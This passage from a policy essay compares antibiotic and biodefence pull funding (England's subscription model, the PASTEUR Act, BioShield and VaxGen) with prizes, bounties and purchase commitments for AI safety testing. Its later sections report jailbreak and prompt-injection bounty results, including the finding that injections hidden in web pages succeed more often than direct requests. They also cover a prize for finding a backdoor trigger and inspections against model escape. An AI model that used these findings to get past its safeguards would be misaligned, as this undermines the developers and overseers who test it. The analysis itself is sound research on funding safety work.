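| 70–79% | £15 million |
| 60–69% | £10 million |
| 50–59% | £5 million |
| Below 50% | No subscription |

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland add payments in proportion to their populations. Contracts run for three years at first, and the NHS can extend them to a maximum of 15. Companies have to guarantee supply and report on their performance, and they must not link their sales staff's pay to antimicrobial sales.

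This system is easier to run than estimating health gains, but a small difference in judgement can change the payment by millions of pounds. A drug that scores 80% instead of 79% earns an extra £5 million a year, or £75 million over 15 years. Companies therefore have reason to tailor their evidence to the criteria. The panel meets in private, though NHS England intends to publish the scores and the reasons for them after it awards the contracts.

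NHS England can also move a drug to a different band, or end the contract if it decides the drug is no longer worth a subscription. Both powers protect taxpayers, but they make income less certain for a company deciding whether to start ten years of research. The ABPI, the British drug industry's trade association, calls for a clearer long-term commitment and early advice on how a product might score in *UK antibiotic subscription model key to supporting antibiotic investment*. In the pneumococcal vaccine commitment, by contrast, donors made legally binding pledges before companies signed up.

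The timetable has slipped as well. In August 2024, NHS England (2024) invited bids for contracts due to start on April 1, 2026. In June 2026, a health minister told Parliament that the awards were likely in November and that the contracts would begin in the first quarter of 2027 (Parallel Parliament, *Antimicrobials*, 2026). A government progress report published on December 4 also gave 2027 as the starting year (Marshall, *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027, while more 'sustained action' needed*, 2026). On this schedule, the expansion will begin about four and a half years after the pilot did.

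The budget for this round is £100 million a year, enough for five drugs in the top band or 20 in the lowest. England alone cannot cover the cost of developing a new antibiotic. The top fee totals £300 million over the full 15 years, while Aerts and colleagues put the cost of developing a new drug at about $2.6 billion. The scheme can have much effect on research only if other countries pay too.

Few governments do this so far. Sweden has piloted a milder version, in which the state pays for each use but guarantees the company a minimum income if sales are low (*Overcoming challenges in the economic evaluation of interventions to optimise antibiotic use*). The European Union adopted a reform of its medicines law on November 25, 2026, and a German research network immediately called on its government to implement a voluntary subscription model (German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical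 reform adopted*).

### The PASTEUR Act

The United States is the most important country without such a scheme, but a bill called the PASTEUR Act would create a much larger one. The Office of Senator Bennet's *PASTEUR Summary* (2026) puts its cost at $6 billion. An earlier version would have provided $11 billion (Pink Sheet's *‘A Game Changer:’ Cures 2.0 Would Provide $11bn In ‘Subscription’ Contracts*). Companies would receive $75 million to $300 million a year for a critically needed antibiotic or antifungal, depending on how innovative and useful it was (AMR Action Fund's *CIDRAP*).

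Members of Congress first introduced the PASTEUR Act in 2020 and have reintroduced it several times, but it has never reached a vote of the full House or Senate, according to CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development*. The latest House version went to two committees on February 4, 2026. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, members will have to reintroduce it.

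One objection is cost. Paying the top rate for ten years would cost $3 billion per drug, so $6 billion would cover two drugs at that rate or eight at the lowest. The top American fee would be roughly twice the English one per person. Regulators also approve many new antibiotics based on trials showing that they work about as well as older drugs, so if the scoring is lax, a large fee could go to a drug that adds little.

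Some of the bill's terms favour companies over taxpayers. A contract would continue even if the government later removed the target microbe from its list of threats, according to AMR.Solutions' *House PASTEUR Act of 2026 Section by Section* (2026). The health secretary could also set aside federal purchasing law where necessary. Guaranteeing the contract makes the government's promise more credible to companies, but the public could pay for years for a drug it no longer needs. Kremer's proposal for vaccines would have released the sponsor in a similar case.

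Supporters cite an estimate by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, that spending $63 billion a year on antibiotic research and access would bring $1.7 trillion a year in benefits. The estimate is a good reason to take resistance seriously, but it covers worldwide spending, including getting existing drugs to patients, so it does not show what $6 billion of American subscriptions would achieve.

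### Project BioShield and the failed anthrax vaccine

Congress has been more willing to spend on biodefence. Letters containing anthrax spores made 22 people ill in autumn 2001 and killed five of them. In 2004 Congress set up Project BioShield, a ten-year fund to buy medicines and vaccines against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It provided $5.6 billion in advance, and two later cuts removed only $25 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. Companies could therefore see that the money existed, an assurance that PASTEUR's supporters cannot yet offer.

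GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) explains that the government could use the fund to sign a contract up to eight years before it expected a product to be licensed, but paid only when the company delivered a product that met the requirements. The contract removed the risk that nobody would buy the finished product, while the company still bore the whole risk that development would fail.

The first and largest contract went to VaxGen, a small biotechnology company, in November 2004. VaxGen was to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million, or $11.70 a dose, with the first 25 million due within two years. The existing vaccine, BioThrax, required six doses over 18 months and then yearly boosters, and the government wanted a vaccine that needed no more than three doses.

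One official put the vaccine's chance of success at 80% to 90%, without using any objective measure of how mature it was. VaxGen itself estimated the chance at 10% to 15%. Industry experts told GAO that a vaccine at that stage usually had about a 30% chance and was five to eight years from completion.

VaxGen's decision to sign made some financial sense. A 10% to 15% chance of $877.5 million is worth $88 million to $132 million on average, before the cost of the work, and VaxGen also expected the government to be flexible about deadlines. Pull funding is less effective at deterring teams with poor chances when the reward is very large and they can hope to renegotiate. Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract* notes that large drug companies mostly stayed away.

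The purchase also disrupted research that the government was already funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had given VaxGen and a British company, Avecia, separate contracts that reimbursed their development costs. VaxGen was still at least a year from finishing its phase 2 trials and had not finished testing whether the vaccine would remain stable in storage. After the purchase contract began, the NIH cancelled some later development work to free money for earlier steps that were going badly.

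VaxGen never had more than 120 staff, and it lost its chief scientist at a critical time. It had to fund any extra work itself, because the purchase contract paid only on delivery. GAO thinks a larger company would have coped better, though experts considered the two-year timetable nearly impossible for anyone.

The requirements also changed. Seven months after the award, the FDA published draft guidance on using unlicensed products in an emergency. Officials at the National Institutes of Health had assumed that a stockpiled product would be about 30% of the way to a licence, but the new guidance seemed to require 85% to 90%. VaxGen did not ask the FDA which data it needed until December 2005, more than a year into the contract.

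The government meanwhile bought 10 million doses of BioThrax as a stopgap. The FDA could authorise an unlicensed vaccine only if no adequate licensed alternative was available, and it told VaxGen that its vaccine would be used only after the BioThrax had run out. VaxGen believed the purchase had raised the standard its vaccine had to meet.

In May 2006 the health department gave VaxGen two more years to begin deliveries. In November the FDA halted the next trial because VaxGen had not shown that the vaccine was stable enough, and the health department cancelled the contract in December. Under BioShield's rules, the government did not have to pay for vaccine it never received. But five years after the attacks the government still had no improved vaccine, and GAO reported that other companies now doubted whether it could define what it wanted.

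### Paying before delivery

President George W. Bush signed a law changing BioShield the same day the health department cancelled VaxGen's anthrax vaccine contract, according to CIDRAP's *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006). The law allowed the government to pay up to half of a BioShield award at agreed milestones before delivery. It also let a new agency, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), fund late-stage development directly. BARDA's development contracts provide push funding alongside BioShield's pull funding, which is a promise to buy the finished product.

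Under the new rules, VaxGen could have received almost $439 million before delivering a dose. The money might have solved its cash shortage, but it would not have given the company the expertise it lacked or settled what the FDA required. The government could also have lost far more when the vaccine failed. Milestone payments work better when each one is small and depends on solving a specific problem.

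In 2011, for example, BARDA paid Emergent BioSolutions $500,000 for a year of tests on whether ingredients for its anthrax vaccine, BioThrax, and a planned successor remained stable when frozen (HHS's *Licensed anthrax vaccine undergoes temperature studies* (2011)). If the company met its milestones, BARDA could extend the work to three years and $2.7 million. VaxGen, by contrast, had signed its purchase contract while it still had unsolved stability problems, which eventually stopped its trial.

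BioShield's early contracts, worth $2.3 billion in total, covered products against anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin and radiation. VaxGen's contract made up more than a third of that total and produced nothing. The clearest early delivery was BioThrax, an anthrax vaccine licensed since 1970. The stockpile had received 10 million doses by 2006, and the government then bought 10 million more. BARDA helped Emergent test a successor, which the FDA later approved as Cyfendus, and the government is now buying that too. The anthrax vaccines bought so far are therefore an old product and an improved version of it, both from Emergent.

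### One supplier for anthrax vaccine

The military also buys BioThrax, and in January 2024 it awarded Emergent BioSolutions a contract worth $235.8 million, according to JPEO-CBRND (2024), the Defense Department's office for chemical and biological protection. The government placed an order under that contract without competition because it believed only one company could supply the vaccine, according to the contract database HigherGov. Emergent sells two anthrax treatments as well as both anthrax vaccines.

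The price of BioThrax did not rise sharply in the early years. GAO valued the 56 lots that had expired or would expire by the end of 2009 at about $241 million. If these made up the 10 million doses then in the stockpile, the government had paid about $24 a dose. A 2011 contract was worth up to $1.25 billion for 44.75 million doses (Powers (2011), in *Emergent BioSolutions Lands $1.25B BioThrax Contract*), or about $28 each, an increase close to general inflation. VaxGen had offered its vaccine for less than half as much, but it never delivered any, so its price may have been too low.

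The larger cost of depending on Emergent may be the share of the stockpile's budget that goes on anthrax. The Lown Institute's *How One Firm Put an ‘Extraordinary Burden’ on the U.S.’s Troubled Stockpile* summarises an investigation from the Covid-19 pandemic and contrasts the company's profits from anthrax vaccine with the shortage of equipment that left some health workers wearing trash bags. Officials might not have spent the money on masks instead. But vaccines expire, so a government that wants a constant stock has to keep buying them, which leaves less of a fixed budget for everything else.

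Lock-in also makes it harder for a rival to enter. The incumbent has a licence, a working factory and regular orders, while a newcomer has to spend years on development before it can sell anything. BioThrax's place in the stockpile made a new vaccine less urgent. The government has some bargaining power because Emergent has few other large customers for anthrax vaccine, but it cannot easily demand a much lower price, since it would have no vaccine to buy if Emergent stopped making it.

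A buyer can protect against this by funding two developers at the start, as the National Institutes of Health did with VaxGen and Avecia. This costs more, and it works only if the buyer supports the second company long enough for it to finish.

### Would the stock work in an emergency?

Three lots of BioThrax, worth over $12 million, expired in December 2006 and January 2007. The health department told stockpile managers to keep the lots in case of an emergency, although FDA rules prohibited their use. GAO recommended destroying them because nobody could guarantee that they were still potent. Counting them in the reserve would have overstated how many people the country could protect.

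GAO also warned that more than $100 million of vaccine a year could be wasted. It proposed sharing one stock with the military, which vaccinated troops regularly and could use older doses before they expired. The two departments had discussed this in 2004 but disagreed about funding and had different legal arrangements for protecting the manufacturer from lawsuits.

A buyer can easily identify an expired vaccine by its date, but it is harder to check a company's promise that it could deliver much more of a drug at short notice. England's contracts require companies to guarantee supply, and since May 2023 the UK Antimicrobial Registry (UKAR) has collected data on how well new antimicrobials work in hospital patients. Neither the guarantee nor the registry proves that a company could meet a sudden surge in demand. The Public Accounts Committee doubts that the UK could scale up its response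 to an epidemic of resistant infections. A buyer could test a supplier's readiness by placing a large order without warning, and a buyer paying an AI evaluator a standby fee could run a similar test.

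## What can prizes and bounties buy?

Once a funder has paid a prize or bounty for a result, it owes the team nothing more, unlike with an availability payment. A prize is a fixed reward for the first or best entry that meets a published goal, which suits a funder that wants a new way of testing. A bounty suits a developer that wants to know how its model's safeguards might fail, because the developer pays for each accepted report of a flaw in a particular system.

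Bounties have proved a cheap way to learn whether people can get an AI model to break its rules. There is less evidence that they uncover unfamiliar dangers. The rewards are also small. OpenAI's top reward for exposing biological misuse risks, $50,000, is less than 3% of the cost of the laboratory trial with novices.

### Prizes for new tests

Britain's Longitude Prize took ten years to produce a winner. Nesta, an innovation foundation, launched it in 2014 and offered £8 million for a cheap, quick and accurate test to help doctors decide whether a patient needs an antibiotic, and which one. The organisers had to extend the deadline, and in June 2024 they awarded the money to Sysmex Astrego, whose test takes about 45 minutes to show which antibiotics should work against a urinary tract infection. The test covers only one type of infection, and the prize did not oblige any health service to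 buy it. AI changes too fast for a ten-year contest, so a prize for AI testing needs to set a goal that teams can reach in months, or reward a method that will still work on later models.

A 2010 law allowed every US federal agency to run prize contests, and agencies have since held hundreds. One of the larger ones was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The contest did not test AI models for danger, but it shows how a funder can make results easy to check. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, so they knew in advance what a good system should find. In the final, the seven teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not known about.

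The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA had already given each finalist $2 million, and had paid seven small companies up to $1 million each before the contest began, so teams did not have to finance two years of work themselves. The finalists agreed to publish their systems. Trail of Bits, which came second, released a version that runs on a laptop.

Prizes for tests of AI models have been much smaller. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, held a contest called SafeBench with money from Schmidt Sciences. CAIS divided $250,000 among eight new benchmarks chosen from nearly 100 entries, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Three winners received $50,000 each, and the other five received an average of $20,000. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark measured safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy its measurements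 were to evaluate.

One of the three top winners, Cybench, measures how well models carry out cyberattacks. The British and American government institutes used it to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. But Open Philanthropy, not the prize, had funded Cybench's creation, through a call for proposals that opened in November 2023, and the institutes were using it before SafeBench announced its winners. By early 2026 leading models could solve nearly all of its tasks, so it is now of little use for judging which model is more dangerous.

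SafeBench paid about $2,500 per entry on average, far less than it costs to build a good benchmark. Teams that needed the money to do the work would have been unwise to enter. A prize of this size mainly rewards work that others have funded, although the recognition may help a good test reach people who could use it.

Some contests offer only recognition. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, offered authorship of a joint paper and, for the best teams, a chance to present their method at a workshop. Teams wrote programs to predict whether an AI system had answered a given test question correctly. The platform tested each program on unreleased answers and computed its Brier score, so nobody had to judge the entries by hand. The score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual result (1 for a correct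 answer, 0 for a wrong one), and lower is better. A program that predicts an 80% chance of a correct answer scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 on that question if the answer is correct and 0.64 if it is wrong. The top ten teams had to publish their code. If such predictions become accurate, evaluators could learn as much from fewer questions.

Delaney favours prizes with similarly checkable goals, above all for technology that verifies how a data centre is using its chips. Another candidate is a supervising model that catches a set share of a stronger model's malicious actions within a fixed computing budget. In one small existing example, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to anyone who could work out the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with. The think tank IFP has proposed that a consortium of government and industry run prize contests for verification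 technology with philanthropic money.

These goals all concern problems that somebody has already noticed. A reader of Delaney's essay suggests rewarding work on unforeseen problems with prizes awarded in hindsight. Juries would give $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in a given year. They would judge each of ten years once a year for the following ten years, making 100 awards worth $1 billion in total. The long gaps would give a neglected warning time to prove correct, but would leave the team that issued it without income in the meantime. Delaney warns that when a panel decides, people learn to produce what the judges like.

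### A month of attacks on AI agents

The best-documented contest for finding flaws is the Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, which ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. The company Gray Swan hosted it, and the UK AI Security Institute sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. The targets were AI agents, models that can act through tools such as a payment system or a database. Participants tried to make anonymous agents break their own rules in 44 simulated workplaces, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records.

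*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models for a share of $171,800. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, with repeated successes against every model. The prizes cost less than $3 per success, excluding platform, staff and computing costs. Automated judges decided most claims within moments, and experts from the British and American institutes settled appeals.

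Attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% when the participant addressed the agent directly. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also tended to work on the others, so a small collection of strong attacks can test many models. The prize money therefore paid for a lasting test as well as a list of flaws. The organisers chose 4,700 successful attacks as a benchmark and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most agents broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. The organisers planned to keep the leaderboard private and to add attacks from later contests.

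The 62,000 successful attacks exposed fewer than 62,000 separate weaknesses, because many were near copies of one another. A pattern that works for one forbidden request often works for others with a few words changed. One such pattern succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on an older Google model and in 33% on a Meta model. The prize rules encouraged this reuse, since some of the money depended on the number of successful attacks. But participants also had reasons to move on to other models and scenarios, because other prizes went to the first person to break a model and new scenarios came out each week.

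Rewards that ignore difficulty also draw people towards easy targets. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest run by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part. About 98% of participants solved the introductory task, but about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. If every solution had earned the same fee, most of the money would have paid for breaking weak defences.

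### Developers' bounties for biological misuse

Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered bounties for "universal jailbreaks", single methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different questions. Someone trying to build a weapon would need help with a series of steps, so one answer that gets past the safeguards is of limited use to them.

Anthropic used bounties to test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first round, in which the company gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got detailed answers to all of them. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded.

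Those hours give some idea of how thorough the search was. At $100 an hour, the same effort would have cost Anthropic over $300,000. The participants bore most of that cost, which saved the developer money but made the bounty a poor way to earn a living. The prototype also refused too many harmless questions, a fault that the bounty gave nobody a reason to report.

Anthropic then revised the filters. *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in the company's own automated tests. In February 2025 the company opened a demonstration version to the public for a week. 339 researchers held more than 300,000 chats with the model, and four teams earned a total of $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks (HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*). The filters could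 therefore be broken despite a good automated score and an earlier failed search. The two rounds tested different versions, so they do not show that the public was better at the task than the invited group.

Later that year Anthropic ran another bounty, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, on filters it had not yet released. A developer that pays for testing before release can fix a flaw before anyone misuses it. The company's report on its safeguards includes the bounty as evidence, and an appendix gives preliminary results from an uplift trial that used a recently discovered jailbreak. The trial matters because a jailbreak alone shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how much the blocked answers would help an attacker.

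OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that made GPT-5 answer ten questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward but cut the questions to five, all about biology. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the contest a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants state their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

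In its July announcement, OpenAI did not say how many people had tested GPT-5.5 or whether any had succeeded. It may have raised the reward because nobody had won it, or because it expected the new model's safeguards to be harder to break. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the two explanations have different implications for the earlier model's safety.

A reward of $50,000 also buys less effort than it may seem to. The entry condition for pull funding implies that somebody with a 2% chance of winning should value the attempt at $1,000, or ten hours' work at $100 an hour. People who spend longer are presumably motivated by curiosity, reputation or the hope of a job. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* (2023) estimated that ordinary software bounties attract about one participant for every $50 of prize money. The Agent Red-Teaming Challenge attracted about one for every $86. These ratios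 are encouraging for a funder who wants many people to try many things, but they are weak evidence of whether a virologist would give up a month for the chance of a reward.

### Paying red-teamers for novelty

One remedy for near-identical reports is to pay more for attacks that differ from earlier ones. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) describes two online experiments on this idea, which recruited 521 and 554 people. (The paper is an unfinished draft, and elsewhere it mentions only "over 200" participants.) The participants all lived in the United States and needed no experience of testing AI. Each held three conversations with a small open model from Mistral and tried to make it produce harassing messages.

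Software scored every reply from 0 to 1 for harassment. It also converted the reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the distance to the most similar earlier reply. That distance became the novelty score. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two payment rules:

control bonus = B × h

novelty bonus = B × h × n

Here B is the maximum standard bonus, h the harassment score and n the novelty score. In the first experiment, n ran from 0 to 1, so the novelty group could earn at most what the control group earned for an equally harassing reply. In the second, n ran from 1 to 2, so the novelty group earned at least as much as the control group. For example, the control group earned 0.8B for a reply with a harassment score of 0.8. If that reply exactly copied an earlier one, the novelty group earned nothing in the first experiment and 0.8B in the second.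 If the reply was as novel as possible, the novelty group earned 0.8B in the first and 1.6B in the second.

Comparing the two versions separates the effect of asking for novelty from the effect of lower pay. Both groups sent similar numbers of messages, which suggests that lower pay did not make participants give up.

The researchers predicted that the novelty group would score higher on the main measure, which multiplied harassment by novelty, but it did not in either experiment. The replies it elicited were at best slightly more novel and were noticeably less harassing, so its average score was lower. This was apparently because many participants already found it difficult to make the model misbehave, and having to be original made it harder.

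The evidence that paying for novelty did harm is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. Rehse and colleagues report p-values of 0.025 and 0.037 for the control group's advantage, but they obtained these after reversing the direction of their planned test. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double both values, putting them at or just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

In the first experiment, each euro of bonus bought more novel harassment from the novelty-pay group than from the control group, partly because the novelty formula paid less for the same reply. In the second experiment, which used a more generous formula, each euro bought less. When the researchers ignored replies with very low harassment scores, the novelty group's output was more novel in both experiments, and at some cut-offs it also did better on the combined measure.

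That last result suggests a workable rule, which is to set a minimum standard of harm and pay a premium for novelty only above it. Rehse and colleagues also suggest splitting the task, so that people first look for neglected topics and then try to produce failures within them. Experts might respond differently from online volunteers, and the model was small and easy to break by current standards. The novelty score also showed participants only how unusual one reply was, not which areas nobody had explored. The novelty group's messages clustered in a different region from the control group's, perhaps because participants shared the same ideas about what counted as unusual.

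### Too many reports

AI has made reports of flaws much easier to write, but somebody still has to check them. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Automated submissions had risen sharply, and Google said many were invalid. It had warned in March about reports of imaginary bugs and of real ones that hardly mattered (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

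Suppose checking a report takes two hours and one report in 20 is valid. The company then spends 40 hours of staff time on each real flaw, which can cost more than the bounty. Banning reports written with AI would be a poor solution, because AI tools, including Google's own agents, have also found serious bugs that people missed.

Rules work better when they make reports easy to check. An organiser can require a demonstration that software can replay automatically. The Agent Red-Teaming Challenge did this in effect by running every attack on its own platform. An organiser could also charge a small deposit and refund it for any report made in good faith. OpenAI screens applicants instead. Screening keeps the number of reports manageable but may exclude talented unknowns, and Rethink Priorities sees finding such people as one of the main benefits of bounties.

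Weak reports were already a problem before AI wrote them. In 2022 OpenAI held a contest for feedback on ChatGPT, which drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that none of the entries had taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, although some added examples of known problems. The researcher mostly blamed the rules, and would now ask each entrant for several examples of the same underlying issue. Such a rule would also help with near-identical attacks, because the organiser could pay once for the whole group.

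A good report of a flaw may be of limited use if the developer cannot act on it. Rethink Priorities expected bounties to do less for AI than for ordinary software because AI flaws are harder to fix quickly. A programmer can often repair a faulty line of code in a day, but no single line makes a model obey a certain kind of instruction, and a filter that blocks one version of the instruction may miss the next.

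### Secrecy and dangerous findings

A non-disclosure agreement protects the public when a report contains a working way around a safeguard against biological weapons, but it also lets a developer keep an embarrassing result quiet. Rethink Priorities warns that a bounty with strict secrecy terms may pay people to withhold examples they would otherwise have published, which can help persuade policymakers to take a risk seriously. It recommends that organisers announce their disclosure policy beforehand and, by default, publish every submission they consider safe to publish.

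For the most serious risks, a developer could publish the number of participants, the hours they spent, the number of successful attacks and whether it has fixed the flaws, without revealing how any attack worked. Anthropic's first round came close to this. An independent body could hold the details and confirm the figures, so readers would not have to take the developer's word.

The search can also be dangerous. If a participant gets a model to produce real instructions for a weapon, those instructions are dangerous even if the participant meant well. The novice trial avoided this by using harmless practice tasks. Bounty organisers can similarly use stand-in questions, but they then have to assume that a safeguard responds to these as it would to real ones. Rethink Priorities advises organisers to review each year whether models have become too capable for public testing, and to stop if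 they have.

Its preferred design would take the decisions away from developers. An independent organisation or a government would define dangerous abilities in advance and pay up to $1 million to anyone who showed that a publicly available model had one. It suggested smaller rewards for two other designs: up to $10,000 for open contests judged by a developer's own panel, and up to $100,000 for trusted testers with extra access to a private system. A $1 million reward might interest a laboratory as well as a hobbyist. But it would pay nothing for evidence that a dangerous ability was absent, and members of the public would still have access only to the finished model.

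### A prize for inspecting rivals

Bounty hunters usually reach a model through the same interface as customers, so they cannot check whether it could escape the computers its developer tests it on, or whether a thief could copy it before release. A prize announced in October 2026 is aimed at those dangers and would pay for AI developers to help inspect one another.

The charitable organisation SFC is offering $5 million to $20 million to non-governmental bodies for what it calls independently supervised and peer-assisted inspections, or ISPA (杨 (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*). Jaan Tallinn, the investor who also backed the AI Safety Fund, will provide at least $5 million and add $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to $5 million more. If other funders gave $10 million, the total would reach $20 million.

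Each inspection involves three organisations. A non-governmental supervisor with experience of auditing AI starts and leads the inspection on behalf of the public. It hires a frontier developer as a contractor to supply expert staff, computing power and AI systems. A second frontier developer agrees to be inspected in order to improve its security and earn trust. If the two developers then swap roles, the second inspection also needs a supervisor.

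Rival developers have skills and equipment that most evaluators lack, including the computing infrastructure to repeat tests like OpenAI's on gpt-oss. They also have a stake in one another's security, because a stolen or escaped model could attack other AI companies as well as the public. Because the money comes from philanthropists, even an evaluator that refuses developers' fees could accept it.

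Because the inspector competes with the company it inspects, it might learn trade secrets or exaggerate a fault to delay a rival's release. Two companies that inspect each other might also be lenient in the hope of the same treatment. The supervisor therefore has to control what the inspecting company sees and write the findings itself, and the supervisor's independence matters more than the size of the reward.

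Even $20 million would be a tenth of the $200 million a year that Anthropic's plans with Accenture imply. That is unlikely to persuade an unwilling frontier developer to admit a competitor. But it could pay a supervisor to negotiate access, draft confidentiality rules and run a first inspection, work that no developer has much reason to fund for a competitor.

Some outside scrutiny may happen without the prize. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An ordinary auditor could satisfy that promise, so the prize would mainly add the staff and computing power that a rival brings.

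## How would an advance commitment or a voucher for AI testing work?

An advance commitment to buy tests could give an evaluator a rough idea of how many it will sell over the next few years, which it needs to know when deciding whether to hire permanent staff. A prize for a first inspection, by contrast, gives no one a reason to prepare for a second. A voucher could be a testing credit, which gives its holder money to spend on tests, or a review voucher, which would give a tester the right to a faster government review. The tester could sell that right to a developer.

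As of December 2026, nobody appears to have run an advance commitment or a review voucher for AI testing. The European Union offers something close to testing credits, but mostly to small companies that want to get an AI product to market.

### Proposals so far

Bengio and colleagues mention advance commitments in discussing resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm from AI. They list these commitments with tax credits, public procurement and lighter regulation as ways to encourage private investment. They also count outside audits as a resilience measure but do not connect them to advance commitments, and their report makes no policy recommendations.

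Delaney suggests an advance commitment for hardware. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has argued for altering data centres so that they can run AI models but not train new ones. A funder could promise to buy a set number of devices that do this, or to pay for a prototype that meets targets for cost and quality. An advance commitment suits these devices better than it suits tests, because the units are identical and an engineer can check a sample before the funder pays, whereas each test is separate work on a different model.

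*Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay on how the OpenAI Foundation should spend its funds, calls for billions of dollars of pull funding. The foundation would first spend a few million dollars choosing the goals. Experts would put a dollar value on each goal, and lawyers and economists would check whether a contract could work. The essay cites an AI model's estimate that designing the pneumococcal vaccine commitment cost $1 million to $2 million, or about 0.1% of the fund. A smaller fund would need almost as much drafting, and $1 million would be 1.7% of a $60 million fund.

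Others have suggested that donors top up the price AI companies pay for auditing tools. None of these proposals sets out terms for buying tests, so the example below is invented.

### A commitment to buy test campaigns

Suppose a group of governments and foundations puts $60 million into a fund to pay for 40 test campaigns a year for five years. In each campaign, qualified specialists spend 1,600 hours (eight people for five weeks) testing whether one frontier model's safeguards hold against one named kind of misuse. The contract specifies their access to the model. They also have to find a weakness that the organisers have planted in a copy of the model. The fund pays the same whether the safeguards hold or fail.

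A laboratory trial like the one with novices would need a separate commitment with its own price. The whole fund would pay for only about 31 such trials at $1.9 million each.

An independent panel decides whether each campaign meets the written terms. The panel should decide by a deadline, such as 30 days, and should not add requirements. *Pulling on AI safety with money* describes how XPRIZE, a foundation that runs large contests, introduced new rules partway through one of them, and many teams dropped out. Several finalists then met the published criteria but failed a more subjective round of judging, and XPRIZE awarded no grand prize.

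The price has to cover both the campaign and the tester's upfront investment. At $100 an hour, the specialists cost $160,000 per campaign. Computing, security and management bring the total to $250,000. To be able to run 10 campaigns a year, a tester also has to spend $1.5 million upfront on recruiting people, setting up secure facilities and developing its methods. In the pneumococcal pilot, the subsidy topped up a price that Gavi and the countries were already paying. Nobody is buying these campaigns yet, so the fund pays the full price of $300,000.

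The tester makes $50,000 on each accepted campaign, or $2.5 million on 50 over five years. If the tester discounts later income by 10% a year, that is worth about $1.9 million today, or $0.4 million more than the initial investment. If the panel rejected just one campaign in 20, the tester would lose money, so the fund has to pay more when the panel is less predictable.

A price of $350,000 would double the tester's margin, but the fund would then buy about 171 campaigns instead of 200. The designers of the vaccine pilot could defend a generous price because they knew roughly how many lives a dose saved, but no one has a comparable figure for a test campaign.

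### Why testers should promise capacity

Suppose the fund paid $300,000 for every accepted campaign until the money ran out. A sole tester running 10 campaigns a year would earn $3 million a year and collect the entire $60 million in 20 years without expanding. If it expanded to 40 a year, it would collect the same amount in five years, but it would have to invest another $4.5 million first.

The fund could instead tie each tester's share to the capacity it promises, as the pneumococcal pilot did. A tester that promised to run 10 of the 40 campaigns each year would reserve a quarter of the fund, or $15 million. It would receive that money as $300,000 for each of 50 accepted campaigns over five years.

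| Payment rule | Campaigns a year | Total payment | Years to collect it | Profit in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capacity rule | 10 | $60 million | 20 | $2.8 million |
| No capacity rule | 40 | $60 million | 5 | $1.6 million |
| Share tied to capacity | 10 | $15 million | 5 | $0.4 million |
| Share tied to capacity | 40 | $60 million | 5 | $1.6 million |

The tester does best by staying small unless the capacity rule applies, in which case expanding is worth an extra $1.2 million. This result depends on the invented costs, and a tester in a hurry for money might expand even without the rule. The rule also can't create specialists, so if METR is right that too few people can run the hardest trials, testers may promise 10 campaigns because they can't staff 40.

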